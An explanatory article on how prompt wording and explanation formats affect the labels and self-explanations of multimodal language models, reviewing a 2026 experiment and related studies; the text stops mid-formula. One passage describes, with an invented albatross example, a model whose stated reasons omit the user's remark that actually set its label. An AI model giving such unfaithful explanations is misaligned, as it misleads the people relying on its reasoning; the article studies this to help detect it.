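# How prompt design shapes the explanations multimodal language models give for image classifications

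## How a multimodal language model classifies an image and explains the answer

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. If a user shows it a photograph of a bird and asks what species it is and why, the model names a species and gives reasons, such as the colour of the head or the shape of the bill. A model's own written account of why it chose a label is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations appeal to people who have to act on the label, such as doctors and field biologists, because they can check the stated reasons against the image.

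A user can ask the model to explain its classification with a sentence of justification, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules or statements in formal logic. This choice may change the label as well as the explanation. Knowing how the model produces both helps explain how a request for reasons could affect the label.

### From picture to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must be converted into vectors of the same kind before the model can use it. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from Alibaba that combine a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The vision encoder, a neural network for images, cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The connecting network then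 compresses every two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, a vector of the same length as those for text tokens.

Qwen3-VL divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and compresses them into 784 visual tokens, the figure given in *VTCBench* (2025). Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, compresses more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder produces 64 × 64 = 4,096 patch vectors from a picture of that size and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token corresponds only roughly to a square 56 pixels on a side, because the encoder also mixes information between patches. An explanation can mention a fine detail correctly only if the detail survives this compression.

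The patch vectors then enter the context like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes of an earlier Qwen model. The context is everything the model has to work with at a given moment: instructions, images, earlier exchanges, and any part of the answer it has already written.

### Why the order of explanation and label matters

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole context. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the context. Then the next step begins. If $x$ stands for the prompt with its images and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

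$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each token depends only on the tokens before it. Engineers call such a model causal, and recent designs still work this way. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, as inserting visual tokens into the text stream for a causal network to process.

The answer can be split into an explanation $e$ and a label $\ell$. If the explanation comes first, the probability of the pair is $P(e \mid x)\,P(\ell \mid x,e)$. The label is conditioned on the explanation, so a different explanation can lead to a different label. If the label comes first, the probability is $P(\ell \mid x)\,P(e \mid x,\ell)$, and the explanation cannot affect the label because the label is already fixed when the model writes the explanation.

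An explanation written before the label can change the label, but it doesn't always. The image may determine the label so strongly that the model would reach the same one after any explanation it is likely to write. Even when the label comes first, the request for reasons can still affect it, because that request is part of $x$. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on self-explanations, raises the possibility that asking a model to explain its prediction may influence the prediction as a difficulty for self-explanation in general. Models that generate working text before the visible reply may also show the label first on the screen after producing several hundred tokens of reasoning.

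This problem also affects experiments on explanation formats. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify images with and without explanations. Their template puts the explanation before the final label. Any difference in accuracy between an explained answer and an answer-only prompt (one that asks only for the label) therefore combines the effect of the longer instruction with the effect of the text the model wrote before the label.

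### Examples in the prompt

In zero-shot classification, the prompt contains a question and the image to classify, called the query image. In few-shot classification, the prompt first shows some labelled example images, called the support set. Researchers call a test N-way K-shot when it has N candidate classes and K labelled examples of each. For example, a 3-way 1-shot test might show one photograph labelled "beagle", one labelled "pug" and one labelled "Siamese", followed by an unlabelled photograph and an instruction to choose among the three names. With five labelled photographs of each class, it becomes a 3-way 5-shot test, and fifteen labelled images precede the query image.

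The support set is $\mathcal{S}=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N\times K}$, and the model must predict the label $\hat{y}_q$ of the query image $x_q$. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The examples affect the prediction only because the model conditions on them as part of its context, just as it conditions a label on an explanation that comes before it.

A correct answer in such a test does not prove that the model used the examples, because its training data probably included thousands of images of beagles. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues told their models to rely only on the visible evidence, not outside knowledge, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model reasoned from the examples or recalled its training data. The explanations raise the same doubt, since a model can describe what beagles generally look like without using any of the photographs.

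### Choosing a name and finding one

The difficulty of the task depends a good deal on whether the prompt supplies the class names. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of prompting models to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They showed 625 photographs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it four names to choose from for each. When they drew the three wrong names at random, the model picked the right one 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 90.7% when they used wrong names that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 names in the prompt, it was 74.7%.

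A model can also name the class freely, but someone must then decide whether an answer that isn't on the official list, such as "seagull", counts as correct. Kisel and colleagues converted each free answer into a vector and took the class name with the nearest vector. On a larger set of 31,250 photographs, GPT-4o did worse this way than with the full list (70.9% against 75.4%), while Qwen3-VL did better (68.7% against 63.9%). Even when instructed to choose from the list, LLaVA-OneVision, one of the models tested, gave a name outside it for 27% of the images.

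The set of candidate labels also affects whether an explanation is adequate. "It has wings" is a sufficient reason to label a bird "albatross" when the alternatives are "teapot" and "tractor", but it doesn't help distinguish an albatross from a gull.

### How well current models classify

Current models distinguish broad categories easily but are still less accurate with closely related ones. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bird photographs at several levels of biological classification. InternVL3, an open model, scored 99.8% on multiple-choice questions that required telling birds from insects and 90.8% on questions about the genus. It scored 61.2% when it had to distinguish species within one genus, such as the black-footed and Laysan albatrosses. The newer commercial models in the study, GPT-5.4 and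 Gemini-3.5-flash, were also less accurate on finer categories.

The more recent *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five rival systems on benchmarks chosen because they still leave room for improvement. On fine-grained discrimination, Astra scored 86.1, humans 96.5 and the other systems between 64.0 and 77.0. On general visual recognition, Astra scored 77.0 and humans 98.9. The widest gap was in microscopy and pathology, where the best system scored 23.8, a specialist model 57.1 and human experts 82.0. The models could often locate a cell nucleus but not identify its type.

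Some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the ImageNet labels. When Kisel and colleagues corrected the labels, GPT-4o's accuracy with the full list rose from 75.4% to 81.3%, although its answers did not change.

### Words from the model, or a map of its sensitivities

Before language models could describe their own answers, researchers mostly used separate tools to explain image classifiers. A common one is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. One way to compute it is to find $|\partial s_c/\partial x_i|$ for each pixel $i$, which measures how strongly a tiny change in the pixel's value $x_i$ would change the classifier's score $s_c$ for the chosen class. The score is most sensitive to changes in the bright areas.

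Such a map is calculated from the network that produced the label, so it is directly tied to that network's computation, though it only approximates the effect of a large change to the picture. It also shows which parts of the picture mattered without showing why. If the map highlights a bird's bill, the reader still does not know whether the colour, the length or the hook at the tip affected the label. The calculation also requires access to the network's internals. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes gradient methods of this sort as nearly impossible to apply to large language models, because the models have billions of parameters and companies often keep them closed.

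A self-explanation needs no access to the model beyond the ordinary prompt, and it can state that a bird's bill is pink and hooked. But the model generates it token by token, like any other text. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the model has no separate record of how it reached the prediction to consult. The explanation may match the process that produced the prediction, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does.

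### Plausible, true of the image, faithful

Readers tend to run together three things that an explanation can get right.

An explanation is plausible if it reads as a good reason for the label, whether or not it is true. "A Laysan albatross, because of the white head and dark back" is plausible, but "because it has feathers" is not, even though the bird has feathers. Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw.

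An explanation is true of an image if the features it names are visible there. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues observed models identifying a flower species correctly but misreporting the number of petals. Such an explanation is plausible to anyone who doesn't count the petals. These mistakes are probably not rare, because models perceive some details much more reliably than others. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Gemini-3.5-flash chose the right description of a bird's belly pattern 78% of the time, but the right description of its tail shape 23% of the time.

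An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's answer depends on. A faithful explanation can still give poor reasons. According to the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the surroundings often identify a European polecat better than the animal's own features do. If a model labeled the animal a polecat because of the woodland behind it and cited the woodland, its explanation would be faithful, but a zoologist would reject it. A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the picture. If a model miscounted a flower's petals as five and its answer depended on that count, an explanation citing five petals would be faithful.

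An explanation is misleading when it is plausible and true of the image but not faithful. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a Laysan albatross and says in the prompt that it looks like one. The model agrees, citing the white head, the dark smudge around the eye and the pink bill. All three features are in the photograph, and an ornithologist would accept them as reasons. The user then sends the same photograph but says it looks like a black-footed albatross, and the model answers "black-footed albatross". The user's remark determined the label, but the first explanation didn't mention it.

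The albatross example is invented, but misleading text can also change a real model's answers. When Yu and colleagues added such text to yes-or-no questions about bird species, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, well below chance. The heaviest blur they applied to the same photographs lowered it only to 65.6%. They scored the answers and did not ask for reasons, so their result shows that text can outweigh the picture, but not how a model would have explained its answer. In the albatross example, someone who only checked the explanation against the photograph would find nothing wrong. Detecting the remark's influence requires running the model again with something changed in the input, which is how researchers usually test for faithfulness.

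## Five ways of asking for an explanation, compared in one experiment

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues varied the kind of explanation the prompt asked for in an experiment for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They showed four models the same labelled examples and query images with five versions of the prompt. One version asked only for a label. Each of the other four asked for a label and one kind of explanation: a short prose justification, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules or a set of axioms in formal logic.

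Average accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only a label and 90.1% when they also wrote axioms. Most of the drop comes from one model in one format, so the results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that explaining is harder than predicting alone.

### The five prompts

All five prompts begin with the same instructions, which tell the model to work out from the labelled examples which visible features separate the classes, compare the query image with the examples, and choose one label from a list. So even the answer-only prompt tells the model to look for distinguishing features, though it doesn't ask the model to write them down.

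The rest of the prompt sets the format. In the free-text version, the model must explain concisely why the visible evidence supports the chosen class over the alternatives. In the feature-list version, it must give the smallest sufficient set of critical, observable features as bullet points. It may use short noun phrases but not full sentences, interpretations or causal explanations. In the rule version, the model must list features of the query image with their values (such as "coat: long"), write if-then rules covering all the candidate classes, and state which rule the query image satisfies, using only the features it has already listed.

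The axiom version is similar but uses description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes and stating what belongs to them. The model writes general statements about the classes, then the facts it observes in the query image, then the general statements that those facts trigger. The last part must contain no ordinary prose.

An invented example shows the difference. A 3-way 1-shot test uses three cat breeds, all with blue eyes and dark faces. In the labelled photographs, the Siamese has a short coat and dark paws, the Birman has a long coat and white paws, and the Ragdoll has a long coat and dark paws. The query image shows another cat with a long coat and dark paws. A model that did everything right might answer as follows.

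| Format | Explanation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | (none) | Ragdoll |
| Free-text justification | The cat has a long coat, unlike the Siamese, and dark paws, unlike the Birman. | Ragdoll |
| Feature list | Long coat; dark paws | Ragdoll |
| If-then rules | Features: coat = long; paws = dark. Rules: IF coat = short THEN Siamese; IF paws = white THEN Birman; IF coat = long AND paws = dark THEN Ragdoll. Check: the Ragdoll rule applies, because the coat is long and the paws are dark. | Ragdoll |
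| Axioms | Classes: $\text{has(ShortCoat)} \sqsubseteq \text{Siamese}$; $\text{has(WhitePaws)} \sqsubseteq \text{Birman}$; $\text{Ragdoll} \equiv \text{has(LongCoat)} \sqcap \text{has(DarkPaws)}$. Query image: has(Query, LongCoat); has(Query, DarkPaws). Triggered: $\text{Ragdoll} \equiv \text{has(LongCoat)} \sqcap \text{has(DarkPaws)}$ | Ragdoll |

In the axioms, $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that everything in $A$ is also in $B$, $A \equiv B$ means that $A$ and $B$ contain the same things, and $\sqcap$ means "and". The statement $\text{Siamese} \sqsubseteq \text{has(DarkPaws)}$ is true of the labelled photographs, but a model can't use it to identify a Siamese, because the Ragdoll has dark paws too. To derive a label, the model needs a statement with the class on the right of $\sqsubseteq$, or an equivalence.

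The researchers chose description logic because a program can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, but they didn't run such a program. Instead, an AI judge (a second model that grades explanations against a written scale) scored the axioms the same way as the prose. The prompt also defines $\sqsubseteq$ loosely, to mean that images of a class "tend to have" a feature, whereas in description logic the symbol allows no exceptions. Even a checked derivation would only establish that the label follows from the stated features, not that the image has those features.

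The feature-list prompt asks for short noun phrases and for the smallest set that suffices, while the free-text prompt asks for neither. If feature lists are better or worse than prose, the cause could be the list form, the request for a minimum, or both. Separating these effects would take two more prompts, one asking for the smallest sufficient evidence in prose and the other for a feature list of any length.

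The template puts the explanation before the label, and the more formal formats also tend to produce longer explanations. A mistake anywhere in the explanation can carry over into the label. Repeating the experiment with the label first would show how much of any change comes from the instruction alone.

### Models, images and trials

The four models were Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and open Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 8B, and Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout. Gemma 4 came out in 2026 and the others in 2025. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero.

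The images came from four standard collections. CIFAR-10 has low-resolution pictures in ten everyday categories, Oxford Flowers has 102 kinds of flower, and Oxford-IIIT Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog. The Describable Textures Dataset has 47 textures, which are harder to put into words than the parts of an animal. Each test had two, three or four candidate classes, with one or five labelled examples of each. The researchers drew these examples once and reused them for every model and format. Every prompt contained a single query image, so no earlier answer could influence a later one.

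The paper gives two different figures for the size of the experiment. Its tables list 104 observations for each combination of model and format, but an appendix gives a total of 4,608 explained answers. Divided across four models and four explanation formats, that total is 288 per combination.

The larger figure is almost certainly the number of answers. The accuracies for individual test settings are all multiples of one twelfth, and twelve answers in each of six settings on four datasets make 288. The published standard errors, which estimate how far an accuracy might be off by chance, fit as well. For an accuracy $p$ over $n$ answers, the standard error is

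$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Gemini's 96.9% would have a standard error of 1.7 points with 104 answers and 1.0 with 288. The published value is 1.0.

The figure of 104 is probably the number of support sets. If the researchers used each set once for every class in it, with a different query image each time, 104 sets would yield exactly 288 answers. Two to four answers would then share each set, making them less independent than the researchers intended.

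### What each format did to accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last column leaves out Qwen.

| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 VL | LLaMA 4 Scout | All four | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Free-text justification | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Feature list | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
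| If-then rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Axioms | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 92.5 |

The average for all four models falls at every step, which Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues emphasise in their abstract. But the early drops are very small. When asked for a prose justification as well as a label, the models gave about two fewer correct answers out of 1,152. When asked for the axioms, they gave about 42 fewer than with the label alone, and Qwen accounted for about 35 of those.

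The other three models show no steady decline. Together they did best with prose, worst with if-then rules, and slightly better with axioms than with rules. Their accuracy with axioms was 0.8 points lower than with the answer-only prompt, a difference well within what chance could produce in a sample of this size. Qwen's 12-point drop with axioms is far too large to put down to chance, but its drops of 1.3 to 2.7 points with the other formats could easily be noise.

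Qwen's accuracy fell most with axioms when it was given only one example of each class. Its combined accuracy across the one-example settings fell from 93.8% with the answer-only prompt to 75.7% with axioms, compared with a fall from 96.5% to 90.3% with five examples. In the three-class CIFAR-10 tests with one example, its correct answers fell from eleven out of twelve to six. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that a single photograph gives a model little guidance about which features belong to the class and which belong only to that photograph. If Qwen wrote an axiom about an accidental feature and then applied it strictly, it would reach the wrong label.

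Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on textures between the answer-only prompt and the axioms, less than on flowers (3.5), CIFAR-10 (3.8) or pets (4.1). The researchers nevertheless report that it fell most steeply on textures, and suggest that textures are hard to describe formally. LLaMA 4 Scout did better on textures with axioms, rising from 76.4% to 83.3%, but this gain of five answers out of 72 is weak evidence that axioms help with textures. The researchers give its score with axioms as 86.1% in their discussion, but their results for the individual settings average 83.3%.

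The number of labelled examples affected accuracy more than the format did. Going from one example per class to five raised accuracy by 7.0 points on average, almost twice the gap between the best and worst formats.

The tests were also too easy to show much benefit from explaining. All four models labelled every flower correctly with the answer-only prompt, so explaining could not improve accuracy on flowers. With more candidate classes, or classes that are harder to tell apart, writing out the evidence might help a model that would otherwise guess.

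### Nine criteria for a good explanation

The researchers used gpt-5-thinking-mini, a mid-sized OpenAI model, to grade the explanations. The grader received the query image, the candidate labels, the explanation with its predicted label, and a description of the format the explaining model had to follow, but not the support set. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Three researchers also graded a sample to check its scores, and they agreed with it more on some criteria than on others.

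| Criterion | What earns a 5 | Prose | Feature list | Rules | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It mentions every relevant concept in the image | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 |
| No invented details | Every claim is visible in the image | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Counting | All the stated numbers are right | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 |
| Comprehensibility | A non-expert can read it easily | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 |
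| Conciseness | Nothing can go without losing meaning | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Specificity | Every feature is precise and concrete | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| Local discriminativeness | Every feature separates the chosen class from the other candidates | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |
| Instruction following | It obeys every instruction about format | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Coherence | The steps form a valid deduction | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |

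Feature lists contained fewer invented details than prose, with an average score of 4.81 against 4.46. This score rose for all four models, most for Qwen (from 4.35 to 4.83). This may be partly because lists make fewer claims. The judge gave a 5 for no invented details, a 4 for one and lower scores for more, so a longer text had more chances to lose points.

But length can't be the whole reason, because the if-then answers contain more material than a feature list and still scored 4.77. The rule prompt also has the model list features, but it doesn't ask for the smallest sufficient set. This suggests that listing features reduces invented details even without a request for the minimum. The evidence is weak because the rule prompt differs from the prose prompt in several other ways, and the judge and the human graders agreed rather poorly about invented details.

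If-then rules scored highest on specificity and local discriminativeness. The format probably explains much of this. The model has to give each feature a value, which pushes it from "coat" to "long coat", and it has to write rules for the rival classes, which makes it compare the classes. All four models improved on both criteria when they moved from prose to rules, though LLaMA's local discriminativeness barely changed (3.15 to 3.19). Rules did worse than prose on counting and instruction following, perhaps because they involved more numbers and instructions, and so more chances for error.

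The low scores for axioms combine two different problems. On coherence and instruction following, all four models did badly. Their coherence scores ranged from 2.72 to 3.20. On specificity and local discriminativeness, the models differed a great deal:

| Model | Specificity: prose | Specificity: axioms | Local discriminativeness: prose | Local discriminativeness: axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.02 | 3.98 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
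| Gemma 4 | 3.61 | 3.79 | 3.69 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3 VL | 3.85 | 1.09 | 3.75 | 1.69 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 3.43 | 2.57 | 3.15 | 2.69 |

Gemma's axioms named more distinctive features than its prose did, but Qwen's named almost nothing specific and scored 1.06 on coverage, close to the minimum. The researchers describe this kind of failure as reproducing the syntax of the logic without filling it with visual content. Qwen may have copied the placeholders from the prompt, where the sample axioms refer to features as "F1" and "F2", but the published scores don't show whether it did. Copying would help explain its drop in accuracy, because Qwen would have written a long string of symbols with no information about the cat before choosing a label.

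The coherence scores are harder to interpret because the judge's scale is based on how smoothly sentences connect into a deduction, while the axiom prompt forbids prose in the derivation. Some answers were also malformed as logic. A program that checks description logic could distinguish these from valid derivations that simply contain no prose, and the researchers recommend using one in future work.

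### When the criteria conflict with the request

Coverage measures how completely the explanation describes the image, and a judge lowers the score for each relevant concept it finds missing. The feature-list prompt, however, asks for the smallest sufficient set of features. In the cat example, "long coat, dark paws" is a perfect answer to that prompt, but a judge applying the coverage scale literally would mark it down for omitting the blue eyes and dark face, which all three breeds share.

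A low coverage score for a feature list could therefore mean that the model missed something important or that it did what the prompt asked. Feature lists and prose explanations both averaged 3.62 for coverage. Asking for the smallest set of features may have had little effect on how much the models mentioned, or the prose explanations may have been just as selective.

Local discriminativeness has a similar problem, which affects how to interpret the study's main finding about explanation quality. The score depends on the share of an explanation's features that are "pathognomonic", a medical term for a sign that establishes a diagnosis on its own. An explanation gets a 5 if all its features are pathognomonic, a 3 if about one to two thirds are, and a 1 if none are.

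Neither feature in the cat example meets that standard, because the Birman also has a long coat and the Siamese also has dark paws. On a literal reading of the scale, "long coat, dark paws" scores 1, even though the two features together distinguish the Ragdoll from both other breeds and neither is superfluous. A judge may apply the scale more sensibly, but it still favours classes with a single distinguishing feature over classes that only a combination can identify.

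This may help explain why feature lists scored no higher than prose on local discriminativeness (3.62 against 3.69). A model that left out every unnecessary feature would drop the ones that all the candidates share, and its score should rise. Either the models kept some of those shared features, or the judge marked the lists down for features that distinguish the class only in combination.

### Do discriminating reasons go with correct labels?

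The researchers compared the judge's scores with whether the label was correct, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when one shows no overall tendency to rise or fall as the other rises. For local discriminativeness, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.35 for prose, feature lists and rules, and 0.21 for axioms. For coverage and specificity, it was only about 0.13 to 0.18. The researchers infer that a model that has found the evidence separating the classes usually gets the label right and can also explain why.

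That may be true, but the judge sees both the query image and the predicted label, so it could produce the same correlation anyway. Suppose a model calls the Ragdoll a Birman. It could cite white paws, which the cat in the photograph doesn't have, or a long coat, which both breeds have. No feature in the photograph favours "Birman" over "Ragdoll", so a competent judge would tend to give the explanation a low score because the label is wrong, regardless of what the model noticed before choosing it.

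The researchers anticipated part of this problem and told the judge to grade how well the explanation supports the predicted class, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. But a judge that can recognise the cat can't easily ignore that knowledge, and even if it could, it would find no good visible evidence for the wrong breed.

The coherence scores strengthen this doubt. Coherence is supposed to measure only how well the parts of an explanation fit together, so an explanation for a wrong label can still be coherent. Yet for prose explanations, coherence correlated with accuracy at 0.36, slightly more than local discriminativeness did. The judge may have marked explanations down because they argued for wrong labels.

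Differences between the models could also contribute to the correlations, because the researchers pooled all four models when calculating them. Gemini had the highest average score for local discriminativeness, followed by Gemma, Qwen and LLaMA, and their average accuracies follow the same order. The pooled data could therefore show a correlation even if, within each model, better explanations didn't go with correct answers. Hard tests could have a similar effect by lowering both measures.

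The researchers also point to a drop in the average score for local discriminativeness, from 3.86 to 3.40, when the number of candidate classes rose from two to four. No other criterion changed significantly. They take the drop as a sign that more classes make it harder for models to find discriminating features. But the score would fall even if the explanations stayed the same. A long coat distinguishes a Ragdoll from a Siamese but not from a Birman, so an explanation that relies on it would score lower once Birman became a candidate.

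The effect of extra examples is better evidence for their view. Giving the models five examples per class instead of one raised local discriminativeness by 0.26 points with the same candidate labels. More examples may have helped the models find the relevant features. But accuracy also rose, so the judge had fewer wrong labels to mark down.

A cleaner test would hide the query image from the judge and ask only whether the stated features, if present, would separate the predicted class from the others. The researchers ran a second judge with and without the support images, but it saw the query image both times. They could also calculate the correlation separately for each model and test setting. Until someone does these analyses, a reader shouldn't treat a discriminating explanation as independent evidence that the label is right. If the correlation comes mostly from the judge's ability to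 recognise the image, asking the judge to classify the image would be a simpler way to check the label.

### Would training remove the cost?

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with formal explanations because of their instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to carry out requests. They think the models learned to classify images but not to produce formal logic at the same time, and that asking for both in one prompt makes the task too complicated. If so, a model trained to explain its classifications should lose less accuracy when it explains them.

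Two earlier studies trained models in this way, although neither used rules or axioms. In *WISE*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) took ordinary collections of labelled images and automatically generated reasons for the labels. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, to find the visible features in each image. They then used decision trees to choose a short series of features that separated the correct class from the others, and templates to turn the series into sentences stating which features were present or absent.

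One copy of Qwen2-VL, an older relative of Qwen3 VL, was trained to give only labels, and another was trained to give reasons followed by labels. Across eight datasets, the first copy averaged 82.0% accuracy and the second 82.7%. The reasons also became more accurate. When the model reasoned step by step, 50.8% of the features it mentioned agreed with expert annotations before training, and 87.8% did afterward.

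Jiang and colleagues also tested pets and flowers, two of the collections in the experiment on formats. Training on reasons changed accuracy from 94.2% to 93.9% on pets and from 98.7% to 98.9% on flowers, so the trained model could explain its answers with almost no change in accuracy. Unlike the copy trained on labels, it had also practised answering questions about individual features, so the small average gain may not come from the explanations.

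The content of the training explanations matters a great deal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cognition and Explainability of Multimodal Foundation Models with Self-Synthesized Data*, trained LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on three kinds of answer. One gave only the label. Another added a general description of the class, such as a bird guide might contain. The third added features that the researchers' method had detected in the particular image. After four rounds of training, the models had these accuracies:

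| Dataset | Label only | General description | Features of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.2 | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| Dogs | 84.3 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| Aircraft | 87.7 | 82.7 | 92.0 |
| Plant diseases | 94.0 | 24.9 | 97.2 |
| Skin lesions | 81.7 | 8.5 | 85.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 89.6 | 62.7 | 98.7 |

In all six cases, training on features of the image worked better than training on labels, which worked better than training on general descriptions. Shi and colleagues had warned that training on general descriptions leads a model to give generic explanations that lack the details of the specific image. Their feature-based method also generated several answers for each image and kept the one that best matched the detected features, so the results show the benefit of the whole procedure rather than of explanations alone.

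These studies make it plausible that training could prevent the drop in performance when models explain in terms of features, but they don't show whether it would help with axioms. The instruction-tuning hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the experiment's results. Gemini and LLaMA lost almost no performance when they wrote axioms, so the hypothesis could be right only if Qwen's training prepared it less well than theirs did.

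Gemma lost 2 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 12, and model size doesn't easily explain the difference. Gemma has 26 billion parameters to Qwen's 8.8 billion, but it uses only about 4 billion for any one token. Training Qwen3 VL 8B on correct axioms and repeating the experiment would be the direct test.

### How much does ordinary rewording matter?

The researchers wrote one prompt for each format. If rewording a request can change accuracy by a point or two, a difference of that size between two formats may be due to wording alone.

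In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, using 61 prompts in 15 categories. Some prompts changed the layout of the options, some contained spelling mistakes, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning, offered the model a tip or told it to act as a careless student. Changes in phrasing and structure altered accuracy by up to 15% for certain models and prompts.

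Most variation was much smaller. Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated each model's standard deviation of accuracy among prompts in the same category, and the median was 0.78 points. If accuracies are normally distributed with that standard deviation, two prompts chosen at random from a category will differ by about 0.9 points on average. In the experiment on explanation formats, accuracy for the three models other than Qwen differed by 0.8 points between the answer-only prompt and the axioms, which is small enough that wording alone could explain it.

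The comparison is rough, since *Promptception* used different questions and older models. Its findings also varied with the type of model. The open models generally did best with short, direct prompts and were less accurate with step-by-step instructions or elaborate layouts such as JSON. The closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could handle elaborate layouts and did better when prompts allowed them to reason. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored 53.5% when prompted to answer directly with a letter, compared with an average of 55.5% across the prompts, excluding the most extreme results.

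This resembles the contrast between Qwen, an open model that lost accuracy with axioms, and Gemini, a closed model that didn't. But LLaMA 4 Scout is open too, and its accuracy hardly changed. Also, the elaborate layouts in *Promptception* concerned how the question appeared in the prompt, whereas the axiom format governs what the model has to write.

Other evidence suggests that asking for only a label can lower accuracy. In *You May Speak Freely*, Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) asked three open models to identify birds, flowers, cars and other things from lists of 100 to 1,486 classes. In the most restrictive condition, they requested only the name and blocked any output that wasn't on the list. In the freest, the model answered an open question in its own words and then, without the image, picked the class that best matched its answer.

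Averaged over seven datasets, Qwen2.5-VL scored 39.5% in the restrictive condition and 56.4% in the free one. Llama 3.2 went from 37.0% to 45.5%, and InternVL3 from 17.1% to 24.0%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 49.1% in an intermediate condition, which kept the request to give only the name but let the model answer freely before picking a class. Removing that one-sentence request from the prompt raised its score by about 7 points.

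These results are compatible with the experiment on explanation formats, because an answer in the model's own words needn't contain any reasons, and blocking the software's output may itself do harm. The tests were also much harder. Qwen2.5-VL identified only 51.3% of flowers in the restrictive condition, where it had 102 names to choose from, while every model in the experiment on formats identified every flower when choosing from at most four. Still, the results show that a prompt asking only for a label isn't always the best baseline. When the task is hard, some of the apparent benefit of explaining may come from lifting a restriction on the answer.

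Lawrence and colleagues had found that changing a single word could change a model's prediction on photographs of gulls, and that Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy varied substantially between wordings with the same meaning. They therefore averaged their results over 15 equivalent wordings of each question.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If one wording corrects ten mistakes and causes ten new ones, accuracy stays the same while twenty labels change. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured such changes in models that answer questions about medical images. On one benchmark, rewording a question changed the most stable model's answer 3.3% of the time and the least stable model's answer 36.8% of the time. Rewordings that switched between asking whether something was present and whether it was absent caused the most changes, even though the meaning stayed the same.

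Qwen's 12-point drop with axioms is far larger than the usual effect of rewording, but *Promptception* found a few effects of that size. The axiom prompt is also the most complicated of the five, with unfamiliar symbols and placeholders that a model might copy. Asking for the same logic in different words, perhaps with a completed example in place of "F1" and "F2", might not lower Qwen's accuracy. Testing several wordings of each format on the same images would show whether the logic or the particular prompt caused the drop.

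## Asking for the smallest evidence that suffices

The feature-list prompt in the experiment on formats was a request for the smallest sufficient set of visible features. A set of features is sufficient for a label if it determines the label whatever the rest of the image shows. A sufficient set is minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, so removing any feature would leave the label undetermined.

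In symbols, let $F$ be the set of all features, $x$ the image and $g$ the classifier. A subset $S$ of $F$ is sufficient when

$$g(x')=g(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

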